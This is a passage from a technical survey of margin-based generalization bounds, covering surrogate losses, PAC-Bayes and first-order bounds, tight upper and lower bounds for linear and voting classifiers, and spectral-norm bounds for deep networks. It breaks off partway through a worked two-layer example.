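It is much better to run the whole proof with the ramp and change the loss only at the end. The empirical ramp risk is at most the average of any loss that lies above the ramp, so we can replace it with that average and keep the other two terms unchanged. The hinge loss lies above the ramp because the ramp is the hinge capped at 1, and the exponential loss does because e^(−t) ≥ 1 − t. For the ten margins, the best bound is 0.44 with the hinge loss and 0.37 with the ramp. The difference comes mainly from the margin of −0.10, where at γ = 0.15 the hinge loss is 1.67 and the ramp loss is 1.

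### The scaled logistic loss

The logistic loss in the table also lies above the ramp everywhere, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*. Write t = m/γ. For t ≥ 1 the ramp is zero and the logistic loss is positive. For t ≤ 0 the ramp is 1, and the logistic loss is at least log₂ 2 = 1 because it decreases in t. In between, consider the difference

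h(t) = log₂(1 + e^(−t)) − (1 − t).

The function h is zero at t = 0, and its slope is 1 − 1/((1 + e^t) ln 2), which is at least 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 for t ≥ 0. So h is positive on the whole interval.

With more than two classes, e^(−m/γ) is the largest of the terms e^((f(x)_j − f(x)_y)/γ) over the wrong labels j. Replacing the largest term with their sum can only increase the loss, and the result is cross-entropy divided by ln 2, with all scores divided by γ. With γ = 1, this is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 times the loss that most networks already minimise. For the picture of a cat with scores 2.1, 1.6 and −0.4, the ramp loss at γ = 1 is 0.50 and the scaled cross-entropy is 0.76.

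The drawback of the logistic loss is a looser bound. On the ten margins the best value is about 0.58, because that loss is still 0.45 at m = γ, where the ramp has reached zero.

### The softmax loss

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of p, the share that the softmax gives to the correct label:

p = e^(f(x)_y/γ) / Σⱼ e^(f(x)_j/γ).

*Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses p itself in the loss 2(1 − p). If the classifier is wrong, some other label has at least as large a share as the correct one, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least 1. If the classifier is right, the loss is at least 0. The loss is therefore never below the error count, and unlike cross-entropy, it never exceeds 2.

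With two classes, the loss 2(1 − p) equals 2/(1 + e^(m/γ)), whose slope is at most 1/(2γ), half that of the ramp. But its range of 2 doubles the last term of the bound, and it falls slowly as the margin grows. The best bound for the ten margins is 0.52. With many classes, the loss can be larger at the same margin, because it depends on the scores of all the wrong labels and not only on the highest. If 999 wrong labels tie for second place, the correct label's score must lead by 6.9γ before p reaches 1/2.

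Hsu and colleagues accepted this because they compare a large network with a simpler one trained to copy its softmax outputs, a procedure called distillation. The large network's error is at most twice the average distance between the two sets of outputs, plus the simpler network's average softmax loss. In an appendix, they replace the softmax with the ramp, which removes the factor of 2 and halves the confidence term. They note that the argument "mainly needs bounded functions".

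### The Gaussian tail

Another smooth loss comes from adding noise to the weights. Take a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 and inputs of length exactly 1, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation γ to every weight. The margin on an example then becomes m plus Gaussian noise, also with standard deviation γ because the input has length 1. So the noisy classifier errs on this example with probability

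Q(m/γ), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds t.

This loss is 0.84 at m = −γ, 0.5 at zero, 0.16 at γ and 0.02 at 2γ. Each noisy classifier's error count still jumps, but the average over the noise is smooth.

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the error of such randomly drawn classifiers. The price is the relative entropy between the distribution of weights after training and a distribution fixed before seeing the data. Dividing all weights by γ changes no prediction, and it turns the noisy weights into standard Gaussian noise around w/γ. For the distribution fixed in advance, take the same noise around zero. At a weight vector v, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is ⟨v, w/γ⟩ − 1/(2γ²). Averaged over the noisy weights, the first term is 1/γ², so the relative entropy is

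1/γ² − 1/(2γ²) = 1/(2γ²),

whatever the number of dimensions.

Let ê be the average of Q(mᵢ/γ) over the training set and e the true error of the noisy classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ,

ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ ( 1/(2γ²) + ln((n+1)/δ) ) / n.

The left side is at least 2(e − ê)², so e exceeds ê by at most the square root of half the right side. Solving the inequality exactly gives a smaller limit on e. The inequality holds for all w and all γ at once, so we can choose γ after seeing the margins, without a list of thresholds.

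When the classifier without noise, w, misclassifies an example, the noisy version misclassifies it with probability at least 1/2. The true error of w is therefore at most 2e. For the ten margins and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.36 at γ = 0.08, close to the 0.35 that the ramp gives for linear classifiers.

We can also reduce the factor of 2 by counting the noisy classifier as wrong whenever its margin is below γ, not just below zero. When w misclassifies an example, this happens with probability at least 0.84, so the factor falls to 1.19. The average loss on the training set rises, but for the ten margins the bound still drops to 0.33 at γ = 0.07.

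Langford and Shawe-Taylor, in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, showed that a large-margin classifier can be made random in this way with a negligible increase in training error. Their bound left an optimisation problem for the reader to solve. *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* solved it explicitly and found the resulting bound significantly tighter than earlier margin bounds. Biggs and Guedj (2021), in *On Margins and Derandomisation in PAC-Bayes*, give a general treatment of how to get from the random classifier back to the one without noise.

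### What smoothness buys

The ramp has two corners, at 0 and at γ, where its slope changes abruptly. A loss is H-smooth if its slope changes by at most H per unit of margin. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*, show that a non-negative H-smooth loss satisfies

|slope at m| ≤ √( 4H·φ(m) ).

Where the loss is small, its slope is small too. If it were steep there, the loss would fall below zero before its slope could level off.

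The contraction step uses the largest slope anywhere, although a classifier with low training loss has most of its examples where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose we could use the slope at the average loss instead. Writing L for the true average of φ and L̂ for the average on the training set, and leaving out the confidence term, the bound would read L ≤ L̂ + 4√(HL)·R(F). Solving for L gives

L ≤ L̂ + 4√(H·L̂)·R(F) + 16H·R(F)².

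When L̂ is zero, only the last term remains. For linear classifiers, R(F) shrinks as 1/√n, so R(F)² shrinks as 1/n, and halving the penalty takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

This argument is heuristic, because a small average loss does not make the slope small on every example. The full proof restricts attention to classifiers with low training loss and measures the complexity of that smaller class. It adds a factor of log³ n to the last term and a constant that Srebro and colleagues bound only by 100,000. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but is useless as a numerical guarantee at ordinary sample sizes. The range b of the loss appears only in the confidence terms.

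Rounding the ramp's corners with two parabolas gives a loss that still falls from 1 at zero to 0 at γ and has H = 4/γ². Then H·R(F)² equals (2R(F)/γ)², the square of the ramp's complexity term. At γ = 0.15 and n = 10,000, that term is 0.13 and its square is 0.018. So if every training margin reaches γ, the true error is of order 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms. The PAC-Bayes inequality behaves the same way, with much better constants. As ê approaches zero, its upper bound on e approaches a value no greater than (1/(2γ²) + ln((n+1)/δ))/n.

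Not all Lipschitz losses allow this. In an example by Srebro and colleagues, the inputs are 2n perpendicular unit vectors, each equally likely, and each has a target of +1/√n or −1/√n, with the sign unknown. For every n, a linear function with ‖w‖ = √2 fits all the targets perfectly. But n examples reveal at most half of the signs, so under the absolute-error loss any learning method can have an average loss of at least 1/(2√n). Under the squared loss, which is smooth, predicting zero for the unseen inputs gives a loss of only 1/n on each.

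Later work still relies on the link between small loss and small slope. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) uses it to bound how far a trained model's risk exceeds the best achievable risk. When the best achievable risk is of order 1/n and the loss is not too flat around its minimum, the bound is of order 1/n², up to a factor that depends on δ.

### Training on the ramp loss

Even if the ramp gives the tightest of these bounds for a fixed γ, it is hard to minimise during training because its slope is zero outside the interval from 0 to γ. A misclassified example therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, so gradient descent doesn't adjust the classifier to correct it. The ramp is also not convex, so the training objective can have many local minima.

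The ramp is, however, a difference of two convex functions:

ℓ_γ(m) = (1/γ)·[ max(0, γ − m) − max(0, −m) ].

In *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006) used this to train support vector machines. Their ramp starts to fall at a margin s, which they tune, and reaches zero at 1. With s = 0 it is the ramp loss with γ = 1. Each round of training replaces the subtracted hinge with its tangent at the current solution, which leaves a convex problem that a standard solver can handle. No round increases the objective, and the procedure stops after finitely many rounds because the tangents depend only on which examples have margins below s. It may stop at a local minimum.

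The first round can be ordinary hinge-loss training. In the second round, the tangent cancels the hinge's slope for every example whose margin is below s, so raising that example's margin no longer lowers the objective.

The main gain was in size and speed. The weight vector of a support vector machine is a weighted sum of some of the training examples, the support vectors, and the cost of using the classifier grows with their number. Under the hinge loss, every misclassified example becomes a support vector, so on noisy data their number grows in proportion to n. Under the ramp loss, examples on the upper flat part do not. Collobert and colleagues compared the two on four datasets, averaging over ten splits into training and test data:

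| Dataset | Test error, hinge | Test error, ramp | Support vectors, hinge | Support vectors, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 8.8% | 8.8% | 983 | 865 |
| Banana | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1,029 | 891 |
| USPS digits, 10% label noise | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3,317 | 601 |
| Adult (census records) | 15.1% | 15.0% | 11,347 | 4,588 |

With s = 0, the number of support vectors on the last two datasets seemed to grow only as √n. Ramp-loss training took up to twice as long as ordinary training when it started from a hinge-loss solution on the full data. Starting from a solution on a subset made training more than twice as fast on the digits and more than four times as fast on Adult. Test error hardly changed, so these experiments give no reason to expect that minimising the ramp loss improves accuracy.

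### A threshold for each example

So far every example has had the same γ. The proof also works if example i has its own threshold γᵢ, provided the threshold comes with the data and training does not choose it. The contraction step then divides each margin by its own γᵢ. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, the complexity term becomes

(2/√n) · √( average of 1/γᵢ² ).

Small thresholds affect the term more than large ones. If half the examples have a threshold of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the term is the same as if every example had a threshold of 0.134.

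Zhu, Zhao and colleagues use one threshold per class. They minimise a complexity term of this kind while holding the average threshold fixed, which makes each threshold γ proportional to the cube root of the mean squared length of the class's feature vectors. A class whose features are eight times as long gets a threshold four times as large. They compute these lengths during training, so strictly the thresholds are not fixed in advance. Choosing the thresholds from a list fixed before training can repair this, and it loosens the bound moderately. With ten possible values for each of ten classes, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, and the last term of the bound rises from 0.041 to 0.11 for n = 10,000. The same repair fails if training may choose a threshold for every example, because there are then 10ⁿ combinations. The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to n, so the last term exceeds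 3 for any sample size.

Reward models are a recent use of example-specific thresholds. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers train it on pairs in which an annotator preferred one response to the other. The margin m on a pair is the preferred response's score minus the other's, and the usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). To require a larger gap for stronger preferences, developers subtract a threshold γᵢ that grows with the strength of the preference, which gives ln(1 + e^(γᵢ − m)). This shifts the logistic curve instead of stretching it. The shifted loss has a slope of at most 1 and lies above the error count whenever γᵢ is at least 0.54.

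The thresholds usually come from numerical ratings, which annotators may use inconsistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, instead ask which of two preferences is stronger. They use the model's current margin on the weaker preference as the threshold for the stronger one. They treat this threshold as a constant during training, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also clip it to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

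Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model itself on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On a model with 3 billion parameters, one version identified the preferred response in test pairs about 8 percentage points more often than the nearest baseline. Another version, which sampled strong preferences more often, was less accurate on this test but generated better responses. The preferences in these tests came from existing ratings by language models. When a language model judged the pairs directly, they tested only the second version, which improved the generated responses but not the accuracy. The margin bound above does not cover either version, because the thresholds change with the model during training.

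## How tight are margin bounds for linear and voting classifiers?

An upper bound on the error may be high because the proof is loose, or because some classifiers with good training margins do err that often. Telling these cases apart requires lower bounds as well. For linear classifiers and for voting classifiers over a finite base class, the upper and lower bounds now agree up to a constant factor, after work that ran from 1998 to 2025.

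### One ratio for both classes

A voting classifier is a weighted average f(x) = Σ a_h h(x) of base classifiers h from a set H. Each h outputs +1 or −1, and the weights a_h are non-negative and add up to 1. The margin y·f(x) is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share against it, so it lies between −1 and 1. AdaBoost (Freund and Schapire, 1997) builds such a classifier in rounds. Each round trains a new base classifier with extra weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

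Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a letter-recognition dataset. The vote made no training errors after five rounds, but its test error kept falling, from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 rounds. By then the trees had more than two million nodes in total, so a bound that grows with the number of trees would have predicted a rising test error. The margins also kept growing, with 7.7% below 0.5 after five rounds and none after 100.

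The Rademacher complexity of a vote does not depend on the number of rounds. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so some single base classifier always correlates with the random signs at least as well as any vote does. Voting classifiers therefore have the same complexity as H itself, which is at most √(2 ln|H| / n) for a finite H. For linear classifiers with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, on inputs of length at most 1, the corresponding figure was 1/√n. Define

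κ = ln|H| / (γ²n) for voting classifiers,
κ = 1 / (γ²n) for linear classifiers,

and write τ for the margin error at γ on the training set. In both cases the basic margin bound becomes

true error ≤ τ + c√κ,

where c is a constant that may differ from one formula to the next. These formulas leave out the terms in δ, which do not involve γ.

### Rounding a vote

Schapire and colleagues proved their bound with a different argument, based on random sampling, which later proofs have repeatedly reused. They draw N base classifiers independently, picking h with probability a_h, and let g be the unweighted average of the draws. For any input x, g(x) is the average of N random votes, each with mean f(x). By Hoeffding's inequality, g(x) exceeds f(x) by more than γ/2 with probability at most e^(−γ²N/8), and the same bound holds for the probability that g(x) falls below f(x) by more than γ/2.

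There are at most |H|^N possible averages, so a union bound gives a result that holds for every g. The probability that g has a margin of at most γ/2 on fresh data exceeds the fraction of training examples with such a margin by at most √(N ln|H| / 2n), again omitting the term in δ.

It remains to get from f to g and back. If f is wrong on a fresh example, then g has a margin of at most γ/2 there, unless the rounding raised the margin by more than γ/2. If g has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, then f has a margin of at most γ there, unless the rounding lowered it by at least γ/2. Adding up,

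true error ≤ τ + √(N ln|H| / 2n) + 2e^(−γ²N/8).

The first penalty comes from the union bound and the second from rounding. Suppose there are 1,000 base classifiers, a million examples and γ = 0.3. With N = 200, the union bound adds 0.026 and rounding adds 0.21. With N = 1,500, the union bound adds 0.072 and rounding adds almost nothing. The total is smallest at about N = 550, where it is 0.048.

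As n grows, the rounding cost has to shrink along with the other penalty, so N must grow in proportion to (ln n)/γ². This gives the bound that Schapire and colleagues proved:

true error ≤ τ + c√(κ ln n).

Their proof covers all votes and all γ at once. They described the bound as too loose for quantitative predictions and used it to explain the shape of the learning curves. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's Rademacher proof later removed the ln n factor, leaving the bound τ + c√κ.

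### From 1/√n toward 1/n

Both of these penalties shrink only as 1/√n or slightly more slowly, even when every training margin is large. A faster rate is possible because an error probability near 0 is easier to estimate than one near 1/2. If a fixed classifier has true error p, its training error has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.005 for p = 0.5 but only 0.0003 for p = 0.001.

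In the extreme case, the classifier makes no training errors. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this on n training examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). So with 95% confidence, p is at most (ln 20)/n, or 0.0003 for 10,000 examples. The general formula for a fixed classifier, which allows for the largest possible variance, gives an upper bound of 0.012.

Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, obtained the fast rate for votes whose training margins are all at least γ:

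true error ≤ cκ ln n if τ = 0.

Breiman's bound does not have the square root that appears in the 1998 bound. He also reported an experiment that cast doubt on the margin explanation of boosting.

The smallest margin is a fragile quantity, because a single mislabelled example can ruin it. Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a bound that covers every margin error:

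true error ≤ τ + c( √(τκ ln n) + κ ln n ).

They kept the rounding argument but replaced Hoeffding's inequality with one that uses the variance observed in the sample, which introduces the factor τ under the root. When τ is zero, the root vanishes and Breiman's rate remains, and when τ is a constant, the bound has the 1998 form. Larsen and Schalburg note that researchers often call such results first-order bounds. This one is also known as the kth margin bound, because one can set γ to the kth smallest training margin.

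Gao and Zhou give explicit constants, so we can compare the bounds numerically. The table assumes 1,000 base classifiers, all training margins at least 0.3, and δ = 0.05. The first column of bounds uses the rounding argument above with the best N, and the second uses the ramp loss at γ = 0.3.

| n | Rounding argument | Ramp loss | Breiman | Gao and Zhou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 0.082 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
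| 1,000,000 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.022 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.0082 | 0.0070 | 0.0026 |

With ten times as much data, the first two bounds shrink by a factor of about 3 and the last two by a factor of about 8. Even so, the first-order bound has larger constants, so it becomes tighter than the ramp bound only at around a million examples.

Allowing a few training examples to fall below the margin threshold γ can make a bound much tighter. Suppose that ten of a million training margins are 0.05 and the rest are at least 0.3. With γ = 0.05, no margin lies below the threshold, and Gao and Zhou's bound is 0.79. With γ = 0.3, the ten examples lie below the threshold but add almost nothing to the bound, which falls to 0.023.

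The first-order bound does not help when many margins are small. If each of the ten earlier margins, −0.10 to 0.80, occurs 100,000 times in a million examples, the first-order bound is 0.57 at best, while the ramp loss gives 0.23. Ignoring constants, the factor τ makes up for the extra ln n only when τ is below 1/ln n, which is 7% for a million examples.

### The same steps for linear classifiers

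Linear classifiers went through nearly the same sequence. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first bounds of this type in 1999, with a factor of ln² n. Bartlett and Mendelson's Rademacher argument removed the logarithms in 2002, but only from the bound with the square root. In 2003 McAllester used a PAC-Bayes argument to put τ under the root, at the price of an extra term √((ln n)/n) that remains when τ is zero. For a million examples and γ = 0.3, the extra term is 24 times as large as κ ln n, so it cancels the benefit of having no margin errors. (The relative-entropy inequality behind the Gaussian-tail loss avoids such a term.)

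Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines*, removed it by extending the rounding argument to linear classifiers. Linear classifiers have no finite set of base classifiers to draw from, and a grid fine enough to approximate every w in d dimensions has far too many points when d is large. They therefore multiply w and all inputs by a random matrix that maps them into k dimensions, then randomly round each coordinate of the projected w to a multiple of 1/√k. With high probability, the result lies in a set of about e^(ck) points, regardless of d. Each margin changes by more than γ/2 with probability at most about e^(−γ²k/c). So k has the same role as N and must also be about (ln n)/γ².

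| Result | Limit on the true error |
|---|---|
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999, if τ = 0 | cκ ln² n |
| Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor, 1999, any τ | τ + c√(κ ln² n) |
| Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002 | τ + c√κ |
| McAllester, 2003 | τ + c( √(τκ ln n) + κ ln n + √((ln n)/n) ) |
| Grønlund and colleagues, 2020 | τ + c( √(τκ ln n) + κ ln n ) |
| Larsen and Schalburg, 2025 | τ + c( √(τκ ln(e/τ)) + κ ln(e/κ) ) |

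The 2020 bound is Gao and Zhou's formula with the κ for linear classifiers in place of the κ for voting classifiers. When the margin error is large, the 2002 bound is still smaller.

### What no bound can beat

*Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues, 2019) gave the first lower bounds for voting classifiers. The construction is easiest to see with linear classifiers. Take 100 inputs of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and label them at random. As noted earlier, some unit vector w has a margin of exactly 1/√100 = 0.1 on all of them, whatever the labels. Now give one input almost all the probability and each of the other 99 a probability of 1/(10n). A training set of size n misses about 90% of these rare inputs, and the learner can only guess their labels. Any learning algorithm therefore has an average true error of at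 least about 4.5/n, or 0.045κ, even though w classifies every input correctly with a margin of 0.1.

The term with the root comes from noisy labels. Suppose that an input's label is +1 with probability (1 + α)/2, or −1 with that probability, for a small α. The learner needs about 1/α² examples of the same input to tell which, so with fewer it often picks the less likely label. Grønlund and colleagues combine rare inputs and noisy labels, and show that for every learning algorithm there is a data distribution with true error at least

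τ + c( √(τκ) + κ ),

with probability at least 1/100, even though some vote has a margin error of at most τ on the sample.

A margin bound, however, covers every classifier in the class, not just those a sensible algorithm would return. This requirement makes a logarithm unavoidable. Suppose there are 140,000 equally likely inputs, all with label +1. Each has two nonzero coordinates, both equal to 1/√2. One is shared by all inputs, and the other is private to that input. Let the weight vector w be 0.141 on the shared coordinate, −0.141 on the private coordinates of 49 chosen inputs, and zero elsewhere. Then w has length 1. Its margin is zero on the 49 chosen inputs, which counts as an error, and 0.1 on all the others.

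A million random draws leave about 110 of the inputs unseen, and we can choose the 49 from among them after looking at the sample. The resulting classifier has a margin of 0.1 on every training example and a true error of 49/140,000, or 0.00035, while κ is 0.0001. For larger n, an input set of size about n/ln n is enough to leave 49 unseen, so the error in this example shrinks as (ln n)/n rather than 1/n. A valid bound has to allow for such a w, even though no sensible method would return it when all labels are +1.

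With arguments of this existential kind, Grønlund and colleagues raised their second term from κ to κ ln n, which matches Gao and Zhou when τ is near zero. A year later Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, improved the first term as well. In the slightly more general form that Larsen and Schalburg read off from the proof, some vote with margin error at most τ has

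true error ≥ τ + c( √(τκ ln(e/τ)) + κ ln(1/κ) ).

The paper on support vector machines gives the same lower bound for linear classifiers. For both classes, the upper bounds known at the time matched it when τ was constant or below some fixed power of 1/n. For τ in between, the best upper bound exceeded the lower bound by a factor that grows with n. Grønlund and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound was tight for voting classifiers.

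### Keeping the negative terms

Larsen and Schalburg proved the conjectured matching upper bound for linear classifiers in February 2025. In November, *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proved one for voting classifiers. Both proofs start from the rounding argument and reduce how much rounding adds to the bound.

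Let m be the margin of f on an example and m_g that of the random average g. Write P for probability on fresh data and P̂ for the fraction of training examples. Then, exactly,

true error = P(m_g ≤ γ/2) + P(m ≤ 0, m_g > γ/2) − P(m > 0, m_g ≤ γ/2),
τ = P̂(m_g ≤ γ/2) + P̂(m ≤ γ, m_g > γ/2) − P̂(m > γ, m_g ≤ γ/2).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives three differences:

P(m_g ≤ γ/2) − P̂(m_g ≤ γ/2)
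+ P(m ≤ 0, m_g > γ/2) − P̂(m ≤ γ, m_g > γ/2)
+ P̂(m > γ, m_g ≤ γ/2) − P(m > 0, m_g ≤ γ/2).

The union bound handles the first difference. In the other two, Schapire and colleagues dropped the negative terms, which is valid for an upper bound, and bounded each positive term by e^(−γ²N/8). But the dropped terms are nearly the same size as the ones they kept. If rounding often raises the margins of wrong answers above γ/2 on fresh data, it does so about equally often on the training set, so the two effects largely cancel.

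We can measure what is left by averaging over the random draw of g. Each vote in g is correct with probability (1 + m)/2, so the chance that m_g exceeds γ/2 depends on the example only through m. We define φ(m) to equal this chance for m ≤ 0, fall linearly from φ(0) at m = 0 to zero at m = γ, and stay at zero after that. On fresh data, the average of φ is at least the positive term of the second difference. On the training set, it is at most the negative term, because rounding lifts an example with a margin between 0 and γ above γ/2 more often than one with a margin of zero. The second difference is therefore at most the gap between the true and empirical averages of φ.

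Between 0 and γ, φ is the ramp loss multiplied by φ(0), which is at most e^(−γ²N/8). Its Lipschitz constant is at most (c/γ)·e^(−γ²N/c), so symmetrization and contraction apply as they did for the ramp. They bound the second difference by

c·e^(−γ²N/c)·√κ,

and the third difference works the same way. The old price of rounding has gained a factor of √κ. With 1,000 base classifiers, a million examples and γ = 0.3, that factor is 0.009.

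Rounding no longer has to be accurate to within a power of 1/n, so a smaller N is enough. To get the factor τ in the first difference, Larsen and Schalburg group votes with similar margin errors and use a variance-sensitive inequality, which gives about √(τN ln|H| / n). Choosing N of order ln(e/τ)/γ² balances the two costs, and the result is

**true error ≤ τ + c( √(τκ ln(e/τ)) + κ ln(1/κ) ).**

The theorem requires κ to be below 1/e, and the lower bound does not cover sample sizes exponential in a power of |H|. Otherwise, the upper and lower bounds match for every γ, τ, n and δ, up to the constant.

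The linear case, which came first, needed two more steps. All inputs must have length exactly 1 for the rounded margin to depend only on m, so Larsen and Schalburg add a coordinate to each input to bring it to that length. The rounded vector also occasionally falls outside the finite set of grid points. With the smaller k this happens too often to ignore, so they use an infinite sequence of growing grids. The second problem does not arise for votes because a random average of N base classifiers always belongs to the finite set.

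With a million examples and half of the margins below the threshold, ln n is 13.8 and ln(e/τ) is 1.69. Compared with Gao and Zhou's bound, the new bound reduces the required N by a factor of 8.2 and the root term by a factor of √8.2, or about 2.9. The root term shrinks by a factor of only 1.09 compared with the older bound τ + c√κ, which lacks the factor ln n. The table compares the root terms for a million examples, with all constants set to 1.

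| τ | Gain over √(τκ ln n) | Gain over √κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.07 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.3 | 11 |

One could always use the better of the two old bounds, so the actual gain is the smaller number in each row. It peaks at just under 2, near a margin error of 7%. The peak grows with n, but more slowly than √(ln n). Larsen and Schalburg acknowledge that the improvement could be called small. They also leave c unspecified, so calculating a number for a particular classifier still requires a bound with explicit constants, such as the ramp bound.

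### Infinite base classes

Decision trees that split on real-valued features form an infinite class, so the results for finite H, which depend on ln|H|, give no useful bound. The usual substitute for ln|H| is the VC dimension d of H. For example, rules that threshold a single number in either direction have d = 2, because they can label two points in all four ways but cannot give the middle of three points a different label from the other two.

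When H has VC dimension d, the ratio becomes κ = d/(γ²n). If τ is a constant, Rademacher complexity still gives the bound τ + c√κ, because the complexity of H is at most of order √(d/n). First-order bounds are harder because replacing ln|H| introduces a second logarithm. H can produce at most (2en/d)^d patterns of labels on the n training examples and n ghost examples together, provided 2n ≥ d, and the logarithm of that number takes the place of ln|H|. So Gao and Zhou's version for VC classes has κ·ln(n/d)·ln n where the version for finite H has κ ln n.

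Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, reduced this to

true error ≤ τ + c( √(τκ·Γ(1/κ)) + κ·Γ(1/κ) ), where Γ(x) = ln x · (ln ln x)².

The known lower bound is the same as for finite H, but with d in place of ln|H|. For d = 10, γ = 0.1 and a million examples, κ is 0.001. Ignoring constants, the factor multiplying κ in the last term is then 159 in Gao and Zhou's bound, 26 in the new bound and 6.9 in the lower bound.

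Two gaps remain. The last term is too large by at most a factor of (ln ln(1/κ))². Under the root, it might be possible to replace Γ(1/κ) with ln(e/τ), as was done for finite H. Larsen and Schalburg could not extend their technique to this case and leave it open.

The last term matters especially for AdaBoost. Suppose every round finds a base classifier with weighted accuracy at least 1/2 + γ. After about (ln n)/γ² rounds, all training margins are at least of order γ, so τ = 0 and the true error is at most cκ·Γ(1/κ). According to Høgsgaard and Larsen, earlier work had shown that AdaBoost's error on some data is of order κ ln(1/κ), while the best possible algorithm achieves κ. The logarithm therefore reflects a weakness of AdaBoost and not only of the proof. Høgsgaard and Larsen show that training AdaBoost on three independent samples and taking a majority vote of the results removes the logarithm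 from the expected error. Their proof needs a bound with ln(γ²n/d), where the older bounds have ln n.

For very simple base classes and small margins, the dependence on γ can be better than 1/γ². Koltchinskii and Panchenko proved that with zero training error and d = 2, the true error is at most of order (γn)^(−2/3), where γ is now the smallest training margin. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than 1/(γ²n) when γ is below n^(−1/4), or about 0.03 for a million examples. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because their constructions need a base class whose complexity grows at least as fast as ln(1/γ).

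## How are margin bounds extended to deep networks?

The bounds for linear and voting classifiers fix the scale of the scores in advance, but training a deep network does not limit that scale. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores still lowers the cross-entropy loss, and in practice the weights keep growing. In a five-layer ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies every score by 2⁵ = 32. As the weights grow, the margin error at a fixed threshold γ falls to the training error and stays there, while the complexity term grows until the bound is useless.

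### Spectral complexity

Let a network with L layers compute

f(x) = ψ_L( A_L ψ_{L−1}( A_{L−1} ⋯ ψ₁( A₁x ) ⋯ ) ),

where A₁, …, A_L are the weight matrices and each ψᵢ is a fixed function, such as ReLU or max-pooling, with ψᵢ(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant ρᵢ. For ReLU, ρᵢ = 1. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues measures each matrix in two ways:

- The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The product of all the ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖ is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.
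- The row norm ‖A‖_rows is the sum of the lengths of the rows of A. Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit.

The spectral complexity combines the two:

Λ = ( ρ₁‖A₁‖ · … · ρ_L‖A_L‖ ) · ( r₁^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3) )^(3/2), where rᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖_rows / ‖Aᵢ‖.

The Mᵢ are reference matrices, which anyone applying the bound must fix before seeing the data. Write ‖X‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, and u for the largest number of units in any layer, counting inputs and outputs. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all networks and all γ > 0 at once. Up to constants and further logarithms, it reads

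**true error ≤ margin error at γ + Λ·‖X‖·ln u / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ).**

If all inputs have length at most 1, then ‖X‖ is at most √n and the middle term is at most Λ·ln u / (γ√n). For a single layer with one output and M₁ = 0, the matrix is a single row w, so r₁ = 1 and Λ = ‖w‖. This recovers the rate for linear classifiers, up to logarithmic factors.

With Mᵢ = 0, the ratio rᵢ lies between 1 and the number of rows. It is 1 when only one unit has nonzero weights and equals the number of rows for the identity matrix. If all L ratios equal r, the correction factor is L^(3/2)·r. The correction therefore grows only polynomially with depth, and the bound grows exponentially only if the spectral norms exceed 1.

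Earlier bounds multiplied larger norms across the layers, such as the Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is 10 for a 100 × 100 identity matrix, so five such layers give a product of 100,000. Their spectral norms multiply to 1, and the correction factor is 5^(3/2)·100, or about 1,100. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) gives the general version of this comparison. If each of the L matrices has rank r and all its nonzero stretch factors equal 1, a bound based on the product of Frobenius norms needs a number of examples proportional to r^L.

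### A network with two-by-two matrices

Consider a two-layer ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden units, two scores and the matrices

A₁ = [3 4; −4 3], A₂ = [2 0; 0 1],

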